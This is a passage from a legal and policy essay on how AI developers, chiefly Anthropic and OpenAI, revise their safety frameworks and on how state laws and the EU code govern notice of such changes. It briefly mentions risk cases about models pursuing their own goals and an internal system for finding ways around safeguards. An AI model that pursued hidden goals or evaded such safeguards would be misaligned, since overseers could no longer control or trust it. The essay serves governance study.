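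The dates do not prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. It may have thought the old wording had never required protection against these insiders, or had required more than the risk justified. But once the new version was in force, Anthropic only had to show that it met the narrower standard, so outsiders had no direct way to learn whether the model would have passed eight days earlier.

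Anthropic described version 2.2 on its website as a minor revision to a footnote. The edit was minor in that it changed few words, but the footnote determined whether the standard covered the people best placed to take the weights.

### February 2026: the end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 turned this into specific duties, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights. Anthropic also had to pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

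Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published and put into effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

The effect is clearest for AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model that could produce two years' worth of recent progress in one year. At that point, Anthropic had to protect the weights against theft by at least state-level attackers. Version 3.0 has a very similar threshold, but protection against such attackers is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models for harmful tendencies, and publish the results with an outside review.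 Anthropic could do all of this and still have weights that a government could steal.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that reach this research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
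- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their level of protection.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from building a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second does not apply because it depends on every competitor having good safeguards. In a close race, one careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay, and a close race with at least one such company is fairly likely.

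### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were already available.

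The second reason was that the American government had come to put competitiveness and growth first, whereas Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act. The third was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

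A worry about competition was behind all three. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

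A company that changes a promise before the promise requires anything is in a better position than one that waits until the promise is about to bind it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not reach the first of its research thresholds, though it said this was becoming harder to rule out. Reaching that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had for its relevant models, and a written case on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. So version 3.0 does not seem to have spared Anthropic an immediate duty to pause.

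Competition is a less convincing reason for removing the pledge, because version 2.2 already allowed for it. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

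The 2023 original was even stricter. It left open the possibility of substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic relaxed its promise by amending the policy rather than relying on the footnote. It had named the circumstances in which it might relax the promise, but did not wait for them. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while less careful ones pressed on. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Pacific Bell similarly ended its job security policy without waiting for the change in business conditions it had named.

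A defender could reply that the footnote was too narrow because it covered reckless competitors but not safeguards that no company could build alone, or tests that gave no clear answer. That is fair for the most extreme security measures. But Anthropic's example was RAND's highest security level, and version 3.0 recommends roughly the level below that to the industry for its most advanced threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected that it might eventually need more than its minimum, but it had not yet committed to any specific higher level. Anthropic could have kept the minimum and left the rest open.

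Some of the footnote's conditions remain in another form. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its rivals create similar risks anyway, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto such a decision, but it can't veto an amendment removing that power.

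Version 3.0 also added new duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public Roadmap of safety goals. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. But Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the American government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Overall, the rewrite restricts Anthropic's actions much less than before, though it requires the company to explain much more about them.

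### Smaller changes from April to July 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times in the following months. The most important changes were to the research threshold, because it determines when the duties to delay apply and when outside review can become mandatory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, set out two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research and development. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was that AI progress reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, if automation was a plausible cause and could lead to further acceleration.

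Version 3.4 made the second route harder. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had observed before AI contributed significantly. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. New ideas then become harder to find, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI's help, but with that help it stays at 10. This is twice what it would otherwise have been, which meets that part of the test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the rate would also have to reach 20.

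Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process, and that steady progress is not a sign of one. This definition makes sense, but in the example, AI systems would already be doing half the work of advancing AI, and neither duty to delay would apply.

Other amendments tightened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team, but now requires one that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm involved from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

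Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who see a complete Risk Report. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the report without redactions. Anthropic now has to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. In return, it has to disclose when it has removed something from the public report.

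Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. This gives readers a second chance to notice the changes, but only after they have taken effect.

The Roadmap's rules are looser. Anthropic may change the Roadmap's goals, but it says in its policy that it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This is the only limit in either document on Anthropic's reasons for making a change, and it does not apply to the policy itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or significantly altered. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic reported completing this in October 2026, almost three months early, and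 readers can check that claim against the archived wording.

Version 3.1 had also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic could pause without having promised to, but the old pledge was meant to make it pause even when it would rather not.

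### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The second version has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

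OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, but that commitment does not give outsiders any warning of a change.

The April 2025 version added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself for that type of capability. It has to meet several conditions first:

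- it must rigorously confirm that this has happened;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold and set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain. But OpenAI's minimum is low, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk does more to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. The clause also sets no date for the public acknowledgement, so OpenAI could announce an adjustment on the day it made one.

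These conditions apply only when OpenAI uses the clause. Its general power to update the framework has no such conditions, so OpenAI could reach the same result by rewriting the requirements, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risk categories that OpenAI tracks under the framework, without citing a competitor's release.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again. This gave outsiders some warning, but they could not object to particular changes or decide how far to rely on the existing terms without knowing what the new version would contain.

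### How much notice each revision gave

The table uses the dates in the companies' own announcements and logs.

| Revision | Days between publication and effect | Who was told | Effect on the company's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | 0 | The public | Mostly loosened: rival clause added, persuasion removed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | 0 | The public | Loosened: fewer insiders covered |
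| Anthropic, version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | 0 | The public | Loosened on pausing, tightened on reporting |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (2 April 2026) | 0 | The public | Mostly clarified |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (29 April 2026) | 0 | The public | Tightened: more power for the Trust |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 0 | The public | Mixed: weapons threshold redefined |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Not stated | The public | Mixed: research threshold harder to reach, redactions disclosed |

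Anthropic's board and the Trust would have known about changes to the policy before publication, because the policy requires their involvement. Staff probably did too in some cases, since the archived Roadmap goal on finding ways around safeguards dates from 19 February 2026, five days before Anthropic published the version that introduced the Roadmap. Customers, governments and outside researchers had no right to see a draft, except possibly under newer laws.

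A comment period could also have helped Anthropic. Anthropic says that after it released version 3.0, readers pointed out that its research threshold could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, which are different. Anthropic corrected the wording in version 3.1, after the ambiguous threshold had been in force for 37 days.

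## Laws that require AI developers to publish framework changes

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish changes to its framework by the day they take effect. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain material changes. In the European Union, developers who sign a voluntary code must report changes to a regulator. None of these rules requires a developer to announce a change before applying it.

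### California's SB 53

The earliest of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. Its framework rules cover "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with such a model must publish some basic information when it releases the model, but does not need a framework.

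A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

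The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and how the developer updates the framework. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Act sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with a weak framework as long as it publishes the framework and follows it.

The duty to follow a published framework is still a major change. An employee who wanted Pacific Bell to keep its job security policy had to rely on the policy being a contract, but California's Attorney General can sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" without showing that anyone gave consideration for it. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers.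 The Act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a month of skipped tests would be one violation or several.

This duty also covers any promises in the framework about amendments. If a developer commits in the framework to posting changes before they take effect, posting one late would break the law. However, the developer could amend that commitment too.

When a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The Act does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes count. That judgement can matter a great deal. For example, Anthropic described its May 2025 change to the insider standard as a minor revision to a footnote. The Act also sets no standard for the justification. A developer may redact the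 published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why.

### A change made on 1 June

Suppose a developer's framework bars it from using any new model extensively inside the company until it has tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. On 1 June the developer drops this requirement with immediate effect. Under SB 53 it has until 1 July to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. It could start using an untested model on 2 June, and outsiders might not learn of the change for another 29 days.

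If a rule required 30 days' advance notice, the developer would have to publish the change by 2 May, 60 days before SB 53's deadline, to make it effective on 1 June. Employees, customers and officials could object during May, while the old rule still applied. Under SB 53, the developer may have already acted on the change by the time they object.

The more natural reading of the Act is that a developer can apply a change first and has 30 days to publish it. The Act could also be read more strictly. It requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, which could mean complying with the version on its website. The developer would then have to keep running the old tests until it posted the new text. But under that reading, the 30-day period would be of little use for a change that loosens a rule, because the developer could not use the change until it had published it.

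Two other duties shorten the delay in some cases. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report by the release date summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If it released the untested model on 10 June, readers might notice that the report contained no biological test. This duty does not help when the developer only uses the model internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

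The Act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that told a customer on 15 June that it still ran the old tests would probably break this rule. Leaving the old framework online until 1 July is harder to call misleading, because the Act seems to allow it.

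It is also unclear when a developer "makes" a modification. If its board approves a change on 1 June to take effect on 1 August, the developer must publish by 1 July if the period runs from approval, or by 31 August if it runs from the effective date. The first reading gives the public at least a month's notice of this change, but a developer can avoid giving advance notice by making its changes effective immediately.

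SB 53's timing requirements are therefore looser than those in Anthropic's policy. The law mainly adds a legal penalty for a developer that publishes late or not at all.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

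The amended text published by the New York State Senate takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rule on material modifications matches California's almost word for word, so a change made on 1 June would again have to be public by 1 July. New York requires slightly more of the framework itself, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic.

The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Developers must file a statement with the office about their ownership and contacts, but they do not have to send it their frameworks. The office may consider requiring them to do so through regulations. It could then learn of changes directly instead of watching companies' websites, though the Act does not set a deadline for such a filing.

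Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of advanced models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and obtain audits start a year later. It also gives developers 30 days to publish a material modification to their framework and a justification for it. Its maximum penalties match New York's.

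The audits could make the publication rule much easier to enforce. Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, including the rule on modifications. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviations. An auditor might therefore discover in December that a developer had stopped running a test in June without changing its framework, or had changed the framework without telling the public, though by then it would be too late to prevent the violation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and send one to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

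### The European Union's code

The European Union's rules come from its AI Act. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show that they comply in other ways.

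A developer that signs must keep a changelog describing how and why it made each update, with a version number and date. The changelog must include even updates the developer considers immaterial. The developer must also give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. The developer describes in its framework how it confirms updates, which gives it some control over when the five days begin.

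The AI Office therefore learns of a change about three weeks before California's deadline, but the public may learn much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the Code requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risks, and it exempts some models that are no riskier than existing ones.

Under the Code, a developer must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, so the AI Office should have it for about a week before release. Updates have no such rule. A developer could confirm an update on 1 June, release a model under it on 2 June and give the AI Office the update on 8 June. The developer would normally have to provide a separate report on the model by the release date, explaining why the risks were acceptable.

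The Code also restricts the content of updates. A developer must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", so a developer that dropped a widely used test could break its commitment even if it reported the change on time. None of the three state laws has a comparable requirement. The Code's requirement may be the strongest limit in any of these documents, although it depends on what other developers do. If the leading companies all relaxed their safeguards, it would be harder to show that any of them had fallen below the standard.

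The table applies each set of rules to a change that a covered developer makes and applies on 1 June.

| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline | Explanation required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public | 1 July | Justification | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The public | 1 July | Justification | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duties from 2028) | The public | 1 July | Justification | Attorney General |
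| EU Code, for signatories | The AI Office | Usually 8 June | Changelog explaining how and why | European Commission, under the AI Act |

In 2026, only California and the European Union could enforce their rules. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable for existing models only in 2027.

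### Released models and private claims

None of these laws stops a developer from applying a new framework to models it has already released. SB 53 requires a framework for the developer's frontier models without distinguishing old models from new ones, and the other two states' laws use the same wording. A developer could release a model in March with a promise to monitor it for misuse, drop that promise on 1 June and stop monitoring the next day.

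If the developer missed a required test on 20 May and later removed the requirement, it still failed to comply with the framework in force on that day. Nothing in SB 53 excuses that failure once the requirement is gone, so the state has something like an accrued claim, and the Attorney General should still be able to seek a penalty.

The European Code can require a developer to justify a released model's safety again after a framework change, though it doesn't preserve the old terms for that model. Developers must keep assessing a model's risks after release. If a framework change led a developer to weaken a released model's safeguards, and this materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable, the developer would have to update its report on that model. If it deliberately changed the model itself, it would have to finish a new assessment before making the changed version available.

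Members of the public cannot sue under the state laws when a developer breaches its framework. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action. California's law has no such clause, but only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, and the law gives the public no claim over framework breaches. The Code's update rules do not give users a claim either.

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General. An employee who faces retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees. These employees may be the only people who know that a developer is applying an unpublished change. Illinois has similar protections, but the amended RAISE Act has none.

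All three states leave remedies under other laws intact, so a business customer whose contract required the developer to follow its framework could still sue for breach of contract. If the contract let the developer change the framework on whatever notice the law required, these statutes would add little protection, because they let a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. The Fourth Circuit's majority in *Johnson* found a promise to give legally required notice inadequate under Maryland law, partly because it did not guarantee advance notice.

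### The Federal Trade Commission and retroactive changes

The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could prohibit some changes that the state laws allow. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, warned AI companies that changing their published terms quietly or retroactively could violate it. The warning about retroactive changes resembles the prospective-only limit in the arbitration cases, because customers may have relied on the earlier terms when they signed up or shared their data.

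The warning was nonbinding guidance. The FTC could withdraw it without changing the ban, and did not need it to bring a case under the ban.

This position is harder to apply to a safety framework than to a privacy policy. A customer who gave a company her data under one policy can identify the data that the company later used differently. A safety framework mostly protects people who never bought anything from the developer, but the FTC would need to show that the change misled or harmed consumers. Its best case would be against a developer that advertised a specific safeguard to customers, dropped it without telling them and kept selling the product as if nothing had changed. An openly published change that applied only to future models would be much harder to challenge. Customers cannot sue under the federal ban themselves, so they would have to rely on the FTC or find a claim under state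 law.

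## Applying the two limits to a revised safety framework

A private claim over a revised framework would usually have to rest on contract or negligence. In contract law, the prospective-only and advance-notice limits can keep a promise from being illusory, but they cannot create a contract if a developer has only published a document.

### What a published framework may lack

A contract needs a promisee, and a framework on a website does not name one. A business customer is a promisee if its contract requires the developer to follow the framework. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack by one of the model's users probably isn't, because it may never have dealt with the developer or given it anything in exchange.

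The developer must also have shown an intention to be bound, and the evidence on this is mixed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as binding, they write, and Anthropic did not correct them, even though a footnote made the commitment conditional. Anthropic was more careful elsewhere, labelling its descriptions of planned ASL-3 safeguards "non-binding" in 2024 and saying that its Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Under section 2 of the Restatement, the test is what the words justify the other person in thinking, so a court could treat some passages as promises and others as plans.

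Employees come closest to the position of Pacific Bell's managers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and on retaliation against people who report them, and it posted the policy publicly in March. An employee who reports a breach because of that policy can say that the company addressed the policy to her and that she acted on it. It is harder for her to say this about the main framework, since it mostly concerns risks to the public.

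If a court has found a contract or an enforceable policy promise, the earlier rulings suggest whether the developer's right to revise its framework would undo that promise. Those cases did not involve AI frameworks, so the results below are analysis by analogy and not settled law.

### The companies' amendment terms under four rules

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. Under the governance framework, OpenAI's legal team oversees updates, and the company takes material updates to two boards or their committees "for oversight". It then publishes the changes and its reasons "within 30 days of the update", so it can apply a change before outsiders see it.

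Anthropic has to publish by the effective date, and neither company promises a waiting period or exempts released models.

| Rule | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (*Carey*, *Nelson*) | Illusory: no advance notice and no protection for past events | Illusory, for the same reasons |
| Third Circuit (*Blair*) | Probably illusory: changes are public and in writing, but nobody has to accept them | Illusory: a change can apply before anyone outside has seen it |
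| New Mexico (*Sisneros*, *Flemma*) | Illusory: no exemption for accrued claims | Illusory, for the same reason |
| California (*Asmus*) | Probably binding, because the court would require reasonable notice before a loosening applied | Probably binding for the same reason, but with more doubt |

Internal approval would not make either promise binding in Texas, just as it did not make 24 Hour Fitness's promise binding. Anthropic's duty to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more serious check because the Trust is an outside body, but the Trust can only discuss amendments, not veto them. If it had a veto, Anthropic could not drop its promises alone, and its clause would have a better chance under all four rules.

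The Third Circuit's reasoning depended on employees accepting changes by staying in their jobs. Anthropic's revisions take effect on the stated date whatever its customers or staff do. A court could treat continued use of Claude as acceptance, but the policy doesn't require acceptance. OpenAI would have a harder time showing acceptance, since nobody can accept a change that the company hasn't published yet.

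The California rule may matter most in practice because both companies are based in San Francisco. It requires a company to keep a policy in force for a reasonable time before ending it. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy lasted 27 days each, which looks far too short compared with Pacific Bell's six years. But a court might treat all the versions since September 2023 as one continuing policy, which would make this requirement easy to meet.

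Notice is a bigger problem. Pacific Bell's policy didn't mention notice, so the judges could add a notice requirement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both address the timing of publication without requiring advance notice. Under *Peleg* and *Casas*, an implied limit cannot contradict a contract's express terms. A court that followed those cases might refuse to add a notice period, and the promise would then look illusory in California too.

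A ruling that the promise is illusory would not help anyone who wants the safeguard, just as it would not have helped Pacific Bell's managers. Under Judge Wynn's reasoning in *Johnson*, a paying customer might still have a valid contract for the model but no enforceable promise about its safety.

### A model released on 10 March

Suppose a developer releases a model on 10 March under version A of its framework. In version A, the developer promises to monitor for users trying to break into computer systems. On 20 March the developer publishes version B, which drops the monitoring with immediate effect. On 5 April someone uses the model to break into a business customer's network, and the customer sues on 1 June. The customer's contract requires the developer to follow the framework but allows amendments.

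Which version governs depends on which event the amendment clause protects. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the developer also had to give 30 days' notice and version B therefore took effect on 19 April.

| Event that fixes the version | Version B effective on 20 March | Version B effective on 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Release (10 March) | A | A |
| Harm (5 April) | B | A |
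| Suit (1 June) | B | B |

Notice helps in the middle row only because the attack came before the notice period ended. An attack on 25 April would fall under version B with or without the notice period. If the date of the lawsuit decides which version applies, the customer would have to sue within two weeks of the attack to keep version A, even with 30 days' notice.

New Mexico's exemption for accrued claims would not help this customer either. An underpaid employee has a claim on payday because the breach and the loss happen together. With a released model, months can pass between the developer's decision and the harm. On 20 March the developer had not missed a day of monitoring and no attack had occurred, so the customer had no accrued claim. A clause copied from a generous arbitration agreement would leave the customer with version B. To keep the safeguards that came with the model, the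 customer needs a clause tied to the release date.

Monitoring is also a continuing duty. If each day's monitoring falls under the version in force that day, the developer owed it only from 10 to 19 March. The customer could still have a claim if the developer failed to monitor on 15 March and would otherwise have caught the attacker preparing and closed the attacker's account. That breach happened under version A, so the later change does not excuse it, even though the harm came afterwards. The customer would have to prove that the failure led to the harm, which may be difficult. If the developer monitored as promised until 20 March, the customer has no breach to rely on.

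If version A instead promised monitoring for as long as the model was available, and the clause protected releases, the developer would owe monitoring on 5 April and perhaps for years afterwards. That can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that has to keep old models on their original terms may withdraw them sooner.

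### Which version counts in a negligence case

Someone without a contract, such as the hospital, could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. A negligence claim doesn't require consideration, so it could succeed even if the framework's promises were illusory. The hospital could offer the framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may use companies' AI policies, including aspirational public statements, in this way.

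Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed American courts and found that they treat a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive evidence. They disclose using ChatGPT for research and drafting, so their readings of individual cases need checking. A claimant may also argue that a company took on a duty by adopting a policy. According to Lawfare, courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. One developer's framework is not an industry standard, but it becomes more persuasive if other developers take the same precaution.

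The main question is which version was in force when the developer acted. Version A was in force on 10 March, so releasing the model then without the promised monitoring would be evidence of carelessness. By 5 April version B was in force, and the developer could say that it was following its own rules, but this is a weak defence if it had rewritten them sixteen days earlier. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case. Since *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a ruling on tugboats without working radios, courts have been able to find that even an industry's normal practice was careless. Compliance may still help a developer avoid punitive damages, because courts often treat it as evidence against conscious disregard of a danger.

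Version A is still relevant after 20 March because it suggests that the developer had considered this kind of misuse and thought monitoring was feasible. A jury can also judge the decision to adopt version B, and the developer's stated reasons would matter. Replacing the monitoring with a more effective safeguard could look careful, while dropping it only to save money could look much worse.

Changing the website does not erase the earlier text. Anthropic's archive of former Roadmap goals, for instance, would make their old wording easy to prove. It can be harder to establish which version was in force on a given day. If a developer can publish a change up to 30 days after making it, a claimant may need internal records to find out when the old rule ended.

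Now suppose the developer restores the monitoring on 1 May in version C. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts seldom accept a later standard as proof of what a company knew earlier, but may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also generally bars a claimant from using improvements a company makes after an accident to prove negligence, although a court may admit them to show feasibility if the company disputes it. This rule does not restrict the use of version A, because the developer adopted it before the harm.

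### A clause for later releases

A developer could accept both limits and still be free to revise its framework. A short clause might read:

> (1) A change that strengthens a safeguard takes effect when we publish it. (2) Any other change takes effect 30 days after we publish it with our reasons, and applies only to models we release after that. (3) Each released model keeps its safeguards for as long as we offer it. (4) We may change this clause only under (2).

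In the example, version B would take effect on 19 April and would never apply to the model released on 10 March. The customer would still have the monitoring on 5 April and for as long after that as the developer offered the model. Paragraph 4 stops the developer from shortening the notice period and then loosening its safeguards. The clause doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, but it could if it treated first internal use as a release.

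This clause should satisfy the Texas and New Mexico rules for claims about released models, since the terms are fixed before any such claim can arise. It also gives the notice that *Asmus* requires. It has no promisee on its own, so a customer would still need to put it in a contract. A developer could include it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, and California's Attorney General could then enforce it. For OpenAI, that is the governance framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Adding the clause only to Anthropic's voluntary policy might therefore give the Attorney General nothing to enforce.

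Under the clause, the narrower insider standard that Anthropic published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the earlier standard for as long as Anthropic offered the model. Anthropic could have avoided this by delaying the release for about three weeks, but outsiders would then have had a month to question the change before it applied to a new model.

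#### Urgent corrections

Some safeguards turn out to be harmful. A monitoring system might leak customers' data, or a filter might stop engineers from using a model to repair a weakness that attackers are already exploiting. The draft clause is too strict because the developer could not remove that filter from a released model without withdrawing the model.

A fifth paragraph could let the developer suspend a safeguard immediately if keeping it would increase the risk of serious harm. It would have to publish its reason the same day, unless that would help attackers, and restore or replace the safeguard within 30 days. Cost and competition should not count as reasons, because they would justify almost any change. The developer would still judge the risk first, and outsiders may struggle to check its judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that external assessments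 of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised audits.

Few of Anthropic's revisions look urgent enough to need this exception. The company took more than a month to correct even its ambiguous research threshold. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave notice of another change, announcing a new usage policy before its start date of 12 November 2026. That policy applies to users, who need time to adjust, while the framework mainly governs Anthropic's own conduct. But customers and officials could also use advance notice that a safeguard will be removed, for instance to install their own protections.

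#### Promising less to stay free

Developers might respond to the clause by promising less, and Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. They also worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

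The draft clause would restrict developers less than this objection implies, because they could still change their plans for unreleased models on 30 days' notice. If it had applied to version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, the pledge to pause would have ended for new models on 26 March. The clause would therefore give developers little reason to avoid making such a pledge. But it would also do little for people who valued the pledge. The pledge mainly concerned models that did not exist yet, so a prospective-only limit could not protect these people, and notice would give them only a month to object.

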